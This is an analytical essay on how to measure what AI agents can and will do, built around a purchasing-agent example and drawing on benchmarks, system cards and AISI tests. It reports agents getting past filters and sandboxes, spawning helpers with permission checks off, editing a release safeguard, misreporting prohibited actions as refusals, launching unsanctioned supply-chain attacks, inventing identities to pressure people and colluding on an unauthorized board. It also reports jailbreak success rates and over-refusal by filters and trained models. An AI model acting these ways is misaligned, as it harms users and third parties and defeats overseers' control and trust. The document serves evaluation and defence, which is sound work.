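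Every model refused less often when told to use the tools, by between 15.5 and 84.4 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B looked equally safe in chat, where each refused 94 per cent of the requests, but when told to use the tools, Llama refused only 10 per cent and Gemma 78 per cent.

The instructions to behave like an agent made little difference. Merely showing the tools, while still asking for prose, accounted for 35 to 88 per cent of the eventual drop. Removing a conflicting instruction to call tools lowered that range to 23 to 62 per cent.

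To find out why, the researchers compared the models' internal activations just before the first word of the answer. They averaged these over harmful requests ($\mu_H$) and over benign ones ($\mu_B$), and took the direction from one average to the other:

$$r = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_B}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_B \rVert}$$

How far a new request's activations lie along *r* indicates how harmful the request appears inside the model. When the models had tools, a direction learned from chat still scored a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen benign one 76 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The information needed to refuse was therefore still present in the models.

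The reading at which the models refused changed when they had tools. In chat, five of the eight models had a threshold below even the mildest harmful request in the set. With tools, the threshold lay among the harmful requests, and many of the milder ones got through. This fits Ma and colleagues' observation that models could identify a task as harmful and still carry it out.

Refusals were also easier to break when models had tools than in chat. Rodríguez and colleagues ran the same automated attack, with the same search budget, on requests that a model refused in both settings. The attack broke 92 per cent of Qwen3-8B's refusals with tools and 25 per cent of its refusals in chat. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 100 per cent and zero.

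The researchers scored the two settings differently. A program looked for the harmful tool call when the model had tools, and another language model judged the chat answers, so part of the gap may come from the scoring method. They also switched off extended reasoning where they could and tested models without outside filters, so the size of the drop may not carry over to the large reasoning models that companies use as agents. Still, the experiment gives the company a good reason to test its purchasing agent with the bank connection attached (in a sealed copy), instead of relying on the model's record in chat.

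### When the user keeps pressing

A fraudster who gets a refusal can rephrase the request, claim that a manager has approved it, or come back to it ten messages later. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) uses another language model to simulate such users. It tests 13 models in 35 workplace scenarios with 22 types of attack, in conversations averaging 14.7 turns. The agents use working tools in a simulated environment, and the scoring depends mainly on what they do there, such as whether a confidential file leaves the company.

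Some scenarios have a "safe twin", which changes only the detail that made the action wrong. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to send a confidential report to an outside recipient without the required approval. In its safe twin, the recipient is an authorized colleague. An agent with good judgment refuses the first request and carries out the second. The table gives results for six of the models. Its last column covers only conversations in which the agent initially refused.

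| Model | Did the prohibited action | Wrongly refused | Gave way after refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% | 7% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 17% | 8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7% | 10% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 16% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 30% | 47% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 58% | 33% | 60% |

Mistral Large 3 had the most failures of both kinds, complying with requests it should have refused and refusing requests it should have carried out. A general tendency to comply therefore does not explain its failures.

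A low refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean a high rate of harm. GPT-5.6 Sol refused correctly in 78 per cent of the adversarial conversations and did the prohibited thing in only 2 per cent. Many of the remaining conversations presumably ended well without a refusal. For example, an agent that finds a malicious instruction in a document it is summarizing should ignore the instruction and finish the summary.

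Short tests missed most of the failures: GPT-4o did the prohibited action in 5 per cent of conversations limited to one turn and in 22 per cent of full-length ones. All 13 models failed more often with working tools than in a text-only version of the test, by 1 to 14 percentage points.

These figures are preliminary, and some are inconsistent. Llama-3.3-70B completed 97 per cent of the legitimate tasks and wrongly refused 10 per cent, a total of 107 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol first refused and then gave way in 4 per cent of all adversarial conversations, yet did the prohibited action in only 2 per cent of them. Asif and colleagues may have used different sets of conversations for different measures. The large differences between models are probably real, but a gap of two or three points means little.

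### What repetition does to a low failure rate

Suppose 2 per cent of harmful requests get past an agent's safeguards, and each attempt is independent of the others. The probability that at least one of 100 gets through is:

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

Repeated attempts to get past a refusal are not independent, because a person who sends the same request again is dealing with the same model and filter and will mostly get the same answer. If attempts were independent, a 98 per cent refusal rate would be weak protection against somebody who can try a hundred times for free.

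To see how much this matters, suppose that one kind of request in ten gets through 20 per cent of the time and the other nine kinds never do. The average is still 2 per cent. A user who picks one kind at random and sends it 100 times has only about a 10 per cent chance of success, because nine times out of ten the choice was hopeless from the start. More generally, if *p* is the success rate of the request the user happens to choose and $\bar{p}$ is the average over all requests, then:

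$$\mathbb{E}\left[1-(1-p)^n\right] \le 1-(1-\bar{p})^n$$

Repeating one request therefore never gives a better chance than the independent calculation, and usually gives a worse one.

In Asif and colleagues' repeated runs, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 3 per cent of scenario-and-attack combinations on a single run, and in 11 per cent at least once in ten runs. If every run had failed independently with the same probability, the ten-run figure would have been 26 per cent. GPT-4o's failures rose from 23 to 51 per cent, compared with 93 per cent under the same assumption. The failures were therefore concentrated in certain combinations. If GPT-5.6 Sol's average failure rate over the ten runs was also 3 per cent, it failed more than a quarter of the time in the 11 per cent of combinations where it failed at all.

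A more skilled user can push the figure up again. In the invented example, switching at random among the ten kinds of request brings it back to 87 per cent, and working out from the replies which kind is promising raises it further. Asif and colleagues compared simulated users who could read the agent's replies with users who couldn't. Reading the replies multiplied the failure rate by between 1.6 and 4. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest increase, from 1 to 4 per cent. Over 100 independent attempts, that would raise the chance of at least one success from 63 to 98 per cent.

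The 87 per cent figure is thus too high for a user who keeps repeating one request and may be too low for one who learns from refusals. The company can partly control the number of attempts. If it suspends an account after ten refused requests, the calculation that treats attempts as independent gives only 18 per cent.

The UK AI Security Institute found a 40-fold difference in how much expert effort it took to get past safeguards. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours, and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a figure of about six hours for OpenAI's newest chatbot in May 2026. A safeguard delays attackers with that level of skill more than it stops them. Once they have found a way past it, they may be able to use it many times before the developer notices.

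### Knowing when not to act

Sometimes an agent should hold back even though nobody means any harm. If the purchasing agent finds one price on the order and another on the invoice, for example, it should ask before paying. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models for this behavior on 263 pairs of tasks. The second task in each pair differs from the first in one detail of the instructions, tools or environment that makes it wrong to go ahead. To pass, an agent has to do the first task and either decline the second or ask for clarification.

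An agent that always acts or always refuses fails every pair. One that acts at random with probability *q* passes a pair with probability $q(1-q)$, which is at most 25 per cent. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5 per cent of pairs. On average, the models did the right thing on 80.6 per cent of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1 per cent of those they should have left alone.

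Greater skill at the tasks did not bring better judgement about when to stop. Whether a model completed the first task of a pair was almost unrelated to whether it held back on the second (average correlation −0.10). The models were not noticeably more careful when the action would change something, such as by deleting a file, than when they only had to write a report. When the warning sign appeared only during the work, 74 per cent of the failures came after a tool had returned it.

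In one case, three models ordered a bank transfer of $5 million, and only the low balance of the simulated account stopped them.

Some agents also misreported what they had done. In 2.6 per cent of the runs where the agent should have held back, it took the critical action and then claimed it had not. The share was about 10 per cent for GPT-5.1 on tasks that changed something in the environment. Evaluators who read only the final message would have counted these runs as refusals.

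Most of these tasks involve missing information, contradictions or broken tools, so the scores are better evidence of an agent's judgement in ordinary office work than of whether it would help a fraudster. Liu and colleagues ran each task only once per model, and the top two models differ by a tenth of a percentage point, which could easily be due to chance.

It is risky to infer one kind of restraint from a test of another. A model that refuses to help fraudsters, for example, may still follow an instruction hidden in an invoice. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) ranked 12 models on four safety tests covering misuse, malicious instructions hidden in documents, and the pursuit of goals by forbidden means. Agreement among the four rankings, measured by Kendall's *W*, was only 0.10. *W* is 1 when all the rankings are identical,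 and it averages 0.25 for four random rankings.

### Is refusal the right safeguard for actions?

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that developers made a mistake when they carried refusal over from chatbots to agents. If a chatbot writes instructions for making a weapon, the harm is in the text, and withholding the text prevents it. A payment order is different because it looks the same whether or not the company authorized it. The harm depends on how the authority an action uses, written auth(*a*), relates to the authority the user granted, *A*. A safe action satisfies:

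$$\text{auth}(a) \subseteq A$$

The model can only refuse a whole job or accept it, while the company usually wants the job done within limits. The purchasing agent should pay a genuine $6,000 invoice, but not with an access key that opens every account the company has. If it uses that key, a test of refusals still records a success, because the agent was right not to refuse. Li and Zhao conclude that making actions safe requires limiting their scope, and that a check outside the model should enforce the limit.

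They support this with earlier experiments in which training models to reject malicious instructions backfired. The trained models failed at the very first step on 47 to 77 per cent of harmless tasks, compared with 3 per cent for the untrained model. When attacks presented deleting a user's account as a routine test, a trained model deleted it 78 per cent of the time, although the untrained model had refused. The training had apparently taught the model to react to suspicious wording, which these requests lacked.

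Li and Zhao are right that a refusal score can't detect an agent using more authority than it needs. But developers can include information about a model's authority in the text it reads, so Li and Zhao go too far in claiming that the lack of this information means no amount of training can make a model respect its authority. When Asif and colleagues gave their agents the relevant policies and let them look up approvals, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in only 2 per cent of the adversarial conversations. Mistral Large 3 did so in 58 per cent, so giving models this information isn't reliable enough without a check outside the model.

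The best reply to Li and Zhao is that a task can be harmful as a whole even when every step is permitted. If the head of purchasing, who has every permission, tells the agent to forge delivery notes and pay the matching invoices, no step exceeds the agent's authority, because it is allowed to create documents and make payments. Narrowing the scope won't help, because any scope wide enough for genuine invoices also allows these. A person or system has to recognize from the request itself that the agent shouldn't do any of it. Li and Zhao describe refusal as the extreme case in which the permitted scope is empty, and an empty scope is correct for this request.

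Their own definition of a safe action already points this way. It has three conditions: the action accomplishes what the user intends (*C*), stays within the granted authority (*R*), and doesn't obey a malicious request or an instruction planted by an outsider (*B*):

$$S^* = C \land R \land B$$

As written, the definition gives the agent no right answer when the user's intention is malicious, because carrying it out fails *B* and refusing fails *C*. The obvious fix is to require *C* only when the intention is legitimate. Refusing is then the right answer to both the head of purchasing and the fraudster with the stolen account, whose $6,000 payment is within the limit that the bank enforces.

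### One model with two levels of safeguards

In September 2026, Anthropic released the same model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these safeguards for individuals and organizations that Anthropic has vetted, starting with the life sciences.

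The network has the same skills under either name, but a vetted biologist can use it for work that an ordinary subscriber can't. Effective power therefore depends on the whole system, including its filters and the rules about who may use it. The two versions differ only in the areas the extra safeguards cover, so the purchasing agent would probably pay invoices equally well with either.

Fable 5.1's filters also block some harmless requests, and Anthropic expects this to continue. They make fewer of these mistakes than Fable 5's filters did at launch, but they still trigger more readily than Claude Opus 5's. These errors limit the legitimate work that security researchers without vetted access can do with the system.

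Mythos 5.1 refused malicious requests for coding and computer use about as often as other recent Claude models. It handled harmful requests better with the standing safety instructions that Anthropic uses on its own website. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use caught rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters to finish a user's task. Together with related behaviour, such as starting other agents with their permission checks switched off, these cases made up less than 0.01 per cent of the monitored outputs.

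Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 to measure what the model could do, and Fable 5.1 to see what the public would get. A score for Mythos 5.1 may therefore overstate what a subscriber can do with Fable 5.1. A score for Fable 5.1 may understate what a thief could do with stolen weights, because the filters run on Anthropic's servers and would not be stolen with them.

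## Permissions and whether agents keep within them

Suppose the company tells its purchasing agent to pay only approved suppliers, and to get a clerk's signature before paying more than $10,000. The bank enforces the $10,000 limit on the agent's account but accepts payments to anyone. The finance director who wrote the instruction assumed nobody would split a large invoice into small payments, so she didn't mention splitting. The $48,000 invoice is still unpaid, and five payments of $9,600 would settle it.

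The bank would process all five payments and the instruction doesn't clearly forbid them, but the finance director would object strongly. What people tell an agent it may do, what its credentials and tools technically allow, and what people intend can all differ:

| Action | Told it may? | Technically possible? | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay an approved supplier $6,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pay a supplier who isn't on the list | No | Yes | No |
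| Settle a $48,000 invoice in five payments | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Pay a $12,000 invoice that a clerk has signed | Yes | No | Yes |

An agent's scope is the set of actions that the people in charge have authorized for a task. Evaluators usually have to infer it from the instructions and common sense, and they are most likely to disagree about cases like the split invoice.

AISI ran into this problem in 2026, in a test where agents had to break into simulated networks and retrieve a flag. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems they had to leave alone. AISI also gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. It intended them to leave everything outside the simulated networks alone, but didn't explicitly tell them which uses of the internet were allowed.

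AISI found that an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running without its cyber filters, took the other 2. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code.

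Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, found this entirely unsurprising, since AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet and disabled the filters. These choices explain how the agents could reach real targets, but not why they left such targets alone in the other 112 runs. Evaluators therefore need to measure an agent's behaviour as well as its access.

### Authority that changes during the work

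Permissions can also go out of date. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) defines an agent's effective authority as what it should be allowed to do now, given current evidence, conditions and policy. This is narrower than the role the company assigns the agent, which sets a ceiling on what it may ever do. Effective authority also differs from technical capability, access and feasibility, though people often confuse these. For example, an agent may be capable of making a payment and have an account that gives it access to the bank, but the payment isn't feasible while the bank's system is down.

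In Shajari's notation, *d* is the domain (here, purchasing), *u* is the principal who grants authority (the company) and *g* is the agent. $\mathsf{Act}_d$ is the vocabulary of actions that the rules cover, such as paying an invoice or adding a supplier. $A_{d,u,g}$ is the ceiling, and $A^{(t)}_{\mathrm{eff},u,g}$ is the effective authority at time *t*, which can never exceed it:

$$A^{(t)}_{\mathrm{eff},u,g} \preceq_d A_{d,u,g}$$

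The symbol $\preceq_d$ means "no more permissive in any respect", so the ceiling must also permit every request that the effective authority permits. Some pairs of authorities can't be ranked this way. For example, permission to pay three suppliers up to $10,000 each is neither wider nor narrower than permission to pay any supplier up to $2,000.

Effective authority depends on evidence, such as a test in which the agent read 500 English invoices almost without error. A piece of evidence *e* counts at time *t* only if it is valid and also applies to the current state of affairs, $X_t$:

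$$\chi_e(t) = \text{Valid}(e,t) \land \text{Applicable}(e, X_t)$$

If the company buys a Japanese subsidiary, the old test is still valid but provides little evidence of how well the agent handles Japanese invoices. The model, the bank account and the ceiling stay the same, but the policy might cut the agent's limit on those invoices to $1,000, or require a clerk's approval, until somebody has tested the agent on them.

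A counter called the authority epoch goes up by one whenever the effective authority changes. In Shajari's example, a trading agent gets approval for an order under epoch 41, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit and starts epoch 42. A program that treats the queued order as already approved will execute it, but one that checks the epoch number at the point of execution will reject it as out of date. OWASP, a software security organisation that Shajari cites, describes the same failure in a procurement agent that gets authorization for a purchase and still uses it after the user's spending limit has fallen.

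The evidence that the scheme works is limited. Shajari tested a prototype with a simulated broker, and it rejected outdated orders at a local gateway. He doesn't claim that the result carries over to other domains. The scheme can respond only to changes it detects, and somebody has to record the assumptions behind each test. If nobody at the company had noted that all 500 invoices were in English, buying the subsidiary would not have reduced the agent's authority.

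Effective authority is what an agent should be allowed to do, while effective power is what it can do. The company can estimate how far an agent's power exceeds its authority by mapping its access and watching what it does when it meets a restriction.

### Mapping what an agent can reach

To map an agent's access, evaluators start with the set $S_0$ of everything its own tools and credentials can open. They add whatever the agent could obtain by using those, such as passwords stored in a folder it can read, and repeat until nothing new turns up. If *R* is the resulting set and *N* is what the task needs, the excess access is:

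$$E = R \setminus N$$

Suppose the company does this for its purchasing agent and finds the following.

| Access | How the agent gets it | Needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices, orders and delivery records | Its own account | Yes |
| Make payments of up to $10,000 | Its own account | Yes |
| Edit suppliers' bank details | Its own account | No |
| Read the whole finance folder | Its own account | No |
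| Change employees' bank details in the payroll system | A password saved in the finance folder | No |

Three of the five items are excess. A list of the account's permissions would have shown only two of these three, because the agent can reach payroll through a file that someone else left in the folder. Closing the agent's access to the folder removes two of the excess items.

Counting excess items is a crude measure because some matter far more than others. The right to edit suppliers' bank details undermines the rule about approved suppliers, because the agent could keep an approved supplier's name and change the account number. If the bank accepts 40 payments a day at the $10,000 limit, up to $400,000 a day could go to the wrong account. Reading old budget files in the finance folder, by contrast, might cost the company nothing. A useful map therefore records the worst plausible result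 of each excess item, as well as any pairs that look harmless separately but are dangerous together.

Indirect routes like the payroll password also turn up in software work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulated task in which a user asked GPT-6 Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. The agent found a secret token in the running service's settings and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, as if it were that service. Nobody had authorized it to take the token. An access map for that agent should have included everything the token gave access to.

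An access map, like a capability test, gives a lower bound on what an agent can reach, because it is hard to know when the map is complete. AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sealed environment on its own research platform and took steps to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A more skilled agent may also find routes that the people who made the map missed. In the joint testing exercise, for example, agents that had lost their Python tool started Python from the command line.

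The map has to describe the access an agent actually had at the time. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine recommends recording an agent's active permissions and the scope of each active credential whenever it takes a consequential action, because a written policy of minimal access doesn't prove that the access was minimal.

### When an agent meets a restriction

Having excess access doesn't mean the agent will use it. To measure whether it does, evaluators can block the direct route to a goal, leave a forbidden way round, and count how often the agent stays within its scope:

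$$K = 1 - \frac{\text{runs with an unauthorized attempt}}{\text{runs in which the agent met the restriction}}$$

The scope-keeping rate depends heavily on which runs are counted. If the purchasing agent encounters the bank limit in 100 of 1,000 runs and evades it in 50 of those, its rate is 50 per cent. Dividing by all 1,000 runs would give a misleading 95 per cent. As with refusal rates, evaluators should also report how often the agent finishes the job in an authorized way.

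OpenAI ran three tests of this kind on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The first involves Auto-review, a second model that checks certain commands before the agent can execute them. Each run starts just after Auto-review has rejected a command, with an instruction not to try anything similar. The agent fails if it tries a similar command or exploits a gap in the checker's settings. In the second test, the agent meets a warning or an access error in its working environment. The third uses very hard hacking exercises with a second flag hidden as a decoy in infrastructure outside the assigned target. The table gives the share of runs in which each model, at its maximum reasoning effort, tried to get round the restriction.

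| Restriction | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection by the automatic checker | 5% | 0% |
| Warning or access error | 64% | 19% |
| Decoy outside the assigned target | 55.4% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on all three tests, but both models' results varied greatly with the kind of restriction. An access error is more ambiguous than an explicit rejection, since it might mean that access is forbidden or only that a link is broken. Most of the situations in the second test also had low stakes, so some of the 64 per cent may reflect persistence that employers ordinarily like. The decoy results are harder to excuse, because attacking the decoy took substantial effort.

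OpenAI built the first two tests after it had finished training Astra, and says it didn't build training exercises to target the third. That reduces the risk that the model had learned the answers. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and it cautions that zero failures in these tests don't show that the model would respect every restriction elsewhere.

In another set of tests, the models did office work in realistic applications, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, an instruction telling the model when to stop and get the user's approval. The figures are percentages.

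| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorized external communication | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The same written policy prevented about four fifths of GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorized transactions and just over a third of GPT-6 Astra's, but it made no real difference to how often Astra leaked data. The effect of an instruction depends on the model and the kind of mistake it is meant to prevent. The first two columns give a good reason to write down when the purchasing agent must ask first, although these tasks were deliberately difficult, so the rates don't predict how often it would make mistakes on ordinary invoices.

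OpenAI also had both models redo the last step of 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff, with another model simulating the tools' responses. A monitoring program flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. In one flagged run, Astra changed a safeguard that blocked the release of unreviewed code. In another, it set up a recurring helper agent, gave it every available permission and turned off approval for individual actions. Astra's rate of 0.063 per cent would amount to about 630 flagged runs in a million tasks.

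### AISI's simulated attacks

In September 2026, AISI published results that were much less favourable to GPT-6 Astra. Before the model's public release, AISI had tested it on difficult cybersecurity tasks to see whether it would attack targets outside its scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which inserts malicious code into software that other people's systems rely on, in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute correct security reviews.

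Ordinary users should expect a much lower rate than these percentages, because AISI tested the agent under the conditions in which it was most likely to leave its scope. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that other language models simulated everything the agent saw and did, so no real system was at risk. AISI had turned off the cyber filters that would normally block such attacks, so that it could see what the model would attempt without them. According to the system card, earlier attempts at the assigned task had failed in these scenarios, and internet access seemed to be available by accident.

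The wording of the instructions made a large difference. In results that OpenAI published earlier that month, Astra left its scope in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was in bounds. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500 (0.4 per cent), though the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.4 per cent. The 12 and 29.2 per cent figures presumably come from different sets of runs, so comparisons within each set are safer.

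Astra also asked for permission in most cases (81 per cent, according to OpenAI's summary), which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when its own reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. The summary puts the share that went ahead after only automated messages at 27 per cent. In a subset of runs chosen because they were likely to produce violations, Astra's reasoning mentioned scope every time, so it evidently considered the boundary, but it often crossed it anyway.

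AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly recognized that the targets were fake, the results would be weak evidence of how it would treat real ones. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly concluded that parts of a real environment were simulated and then acted on them. A model that attacks whenever it believes its surroundings are simulated can therefore damage real systems by mistake.

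OpenAI's tests and AISI's rank the two models in opposite orders. Skill may explain part of the difference, because AISI's headline figures include only completed attacks, and a weaker model might attempt an attack and fail. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since AISI also found that the more skilled model had a higher rate of unsanctioned attack activity in general. The tests also used different temptations. OpenAI's was decoy infrastructure next to the assigned target, and AISI's was what looked like an open internet. A model can get better at resisting one temptation while getting worse at resisting another, so a company choosing an agent should look for a test whose restrictions resemble its own.

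### Incidents outside simulations

Some agents have gone beyond their scope on real systems. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines got round access restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and opened files that weren't public. According to the newspaper Mint, OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. Services Australia, the agency concerned, didn't hear of the access until 10 September, 84 days later.

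The Medicare case is particularly relevant to companies because the agent was assigned ordinary research and nobody had asked it to break into anything. AISI's tests can't show how often an agent will break into something during clerical work.

In the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents got past the controls on their internet access by exploiting flaws in shared infrastructure. An investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. A map of what a single agent can access could easily miss such a board. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents four days later.

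Anthropic disclosed later that month that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. A misconfiguration had left a test environment connected to the open internet, so Anthropic's agents had access by mistake. AISI, by contrast, had granted access deliberately, and OpenAI's agents broke through a restriction.

According to Mint, METR's database included 44 incidents by May 2026 in which agents clearly acted against their users' intent. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many tasks agents carried out in the same period and how many incidents went unnoticed. The incidents show that agents do this on real systems, but the controlled tests are a better source for how often an agent goes outside its scope under given conditions.

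### What users approve

Sometimes an agent has a user's formal approval for an action the user didn't want. In September 2026, the technology reviewer Matt Robb was using Meta's agent, Muse, to sell a keyboard. Muse accepted a $600 offer and gave the buyer Robb's pickup address. Robb then discovered that he had set a permission to "Always", and said he had expected Muse to keep asking him about offers. Meta said the agent hadn't breached its privacy controls, but promised to make the permission prompt clearer. Both could be right, since Muse may have acted within a setting that Robb had chosen but misunderstood.

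People who use agents for programming often approve the agents' actions in advance. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent.

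Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but an interruption isn't necessarily a check on permissions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), and next most often because the agent was slow or excessive (17 per cent). None of the five reasons Anthropic lists is that the agent had exceeded its authority.

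The agent also stopped on its own. Of these stops, 12 per cent were to request missing credentials or access and 11 per cent were to get approval before acting. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although Anthropic notes that it may not stop at the right moments.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls made through its public interface for developers. About 80 per cent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73 per cent seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks but in 67 per cent on highly complex ones, where approving every step is less practical. These percentages are rough because Claude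 classified the calls and Anthropic couldn't see safeguards further along in its customers' systems. Software work made up nearly half of the calls, and approval habits may differ in other fields, such as accounting.

An approval rate doesn't measure how carefully people read what they approve. *The human in the loop illusion*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article, reports that users approve 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, but a high rate doesn't prove that they are careless. Suppose the purchasing agent sends a clerk 1,000 requests, 10 of which she should reject. If she approves the 990 good ones and one bad one, her approval rate is 99.1 per cent. A clerk who rejects nine requests at random without reading any has the same approval rate, but on average catches only about 0.1 of the 10 bad requests. The company can tell the two clerks apart only by planting bad requests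 and counting how many each one catches.

Developers can let software make some of these permission decisions, as Anthropic has done with Claude Code's auto mode. Willison thinks this is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, because they tire of it. He also notes that auto mode would not have prevented the action in 11 per cent of the cases under discussion.

### Instructions, prompts and enforced limits

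An instruction restrains an agent only if the agent follows it. Clearer wording can help a lot, as shown by the fall from 60 runs to 2 in AISI's scenarios, but nothing physically stops the agent in the remaining cases.

An approval prompt can be stronger than an instruction if the software holds the action until somebody answers. The agent then can't proceed by misreading the rule, although a person can still approve a bad request or grant standing approval by accident. If the agent chooses to ask but could go ahead anyway, the request is no stronger than an instruction. This was the case in AISI's simulations, where Astra asked first and then sometimes treated an automated reply as a yes.

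An enforced limit, such as the bank's, doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, but it has to cover the point where the action takes effect, as Shajari's queued order illustrates. It also has to work as its designers intended. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a misconfiguration in AISI's Zero Energy test put both models further inside the simulated network than the researchers had planned, though the models still had no login credentials or internet access.

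Enforced limits are therefore the strongest of the three in principle, but a badly built limit may restrain an agent less than a clear instruction it nearly always follows. As models get better at finding security flaws, an unchanged limit that held last year may fail. AISI warns that sandboxes, the sealed environments developers use to contain agents, could become less reliable for this reason. An instruction doesn't weaken in this way, but it depends on the model following it, so it needs testing again whenever the company changes models.

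A limit also covers only what someone thought to include. The bank checks each payment separately, so five payments of $9,600 pass. A cap on the total paid against each invoice would stop them, but only if someone at the company thinks of it and the bank can match payments to invoices.

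## Combining the barriers into a measure of power

Tests like those described so far give the company separate measures of how often its purchasing agent refuses, which payments the bank lets through, and the agent's skill and costs. Before changing a setting, the company needs to know how likely the agent is to bring about a particular outcome with all the barriers in place.

### The chain for a single action

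Suppose somebody asks the agent to do something. Let *A* stand for the agent attempting it, *M* for its surroundings permitting it, and *S* for the action succeeding. The agent can't succeed unless it tries and its surroundings let it, so the probability of success is the probability that all three happen. We can write this as a chain, where *b* is the budget and the vertical bar means "given":

$$P_b(S) = P_b(A)\times P_b(M \mid A)\times P_b(S \mid A, M)$$

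Refusals by the model and filters that block a request lower the first factor. The second factor covers only enforced limits, such as the bank's. An unenforced written rule belongs in the first factor, because it works only by making the agent less likely to try. Cost has no factor of its own. The budget mostly affects the last factor, which is a point on the agent's capability curve.

Suppose the company requires a clerk to approve every change to a supplier's bank details, and she approves one in twenty of the changes the agent proposes. The numbers below are invented.

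| Action | Attempts it | Permitted | Succeeds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay an approved supplier | 0.99 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Change a supplier's bank details | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0095 |
| The same, with approval set to "always" | 0.20 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| Rebuild the forecasting system for $50 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Rebuild the forecasting system for $1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

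A test of skill alone would give the first two actions the same score, 0.95, although the agent is 99 times as likely to complete the payment as the other action. If the clerk gets tired of the prompts and sets approval to "always", a change of bank details becomes 20 times as likely, even though the model and its refusals stay the same. For the forecasting system, neither refusals nor permissions matter, and the larger budget makes success six times as likely.

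The table also shows how much removing each barrier would increase the result. A better model could raise the success rate for changing bank details from 0.95 to at most 1. Removing all refusals would multiply the result by 5, and removing the approval step would multiply it by 20. These multiples are reliable only if changing one factor doesn't affect the other two.

Each figure is for one request, so a user who keeps asking may do better. The attempt rate also depends on who is asking and how. A fraudster who presents the change as a routine correction might get the agent to attempt it much more often than 20 per cent of the time.

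### Why rates measured separately mislead

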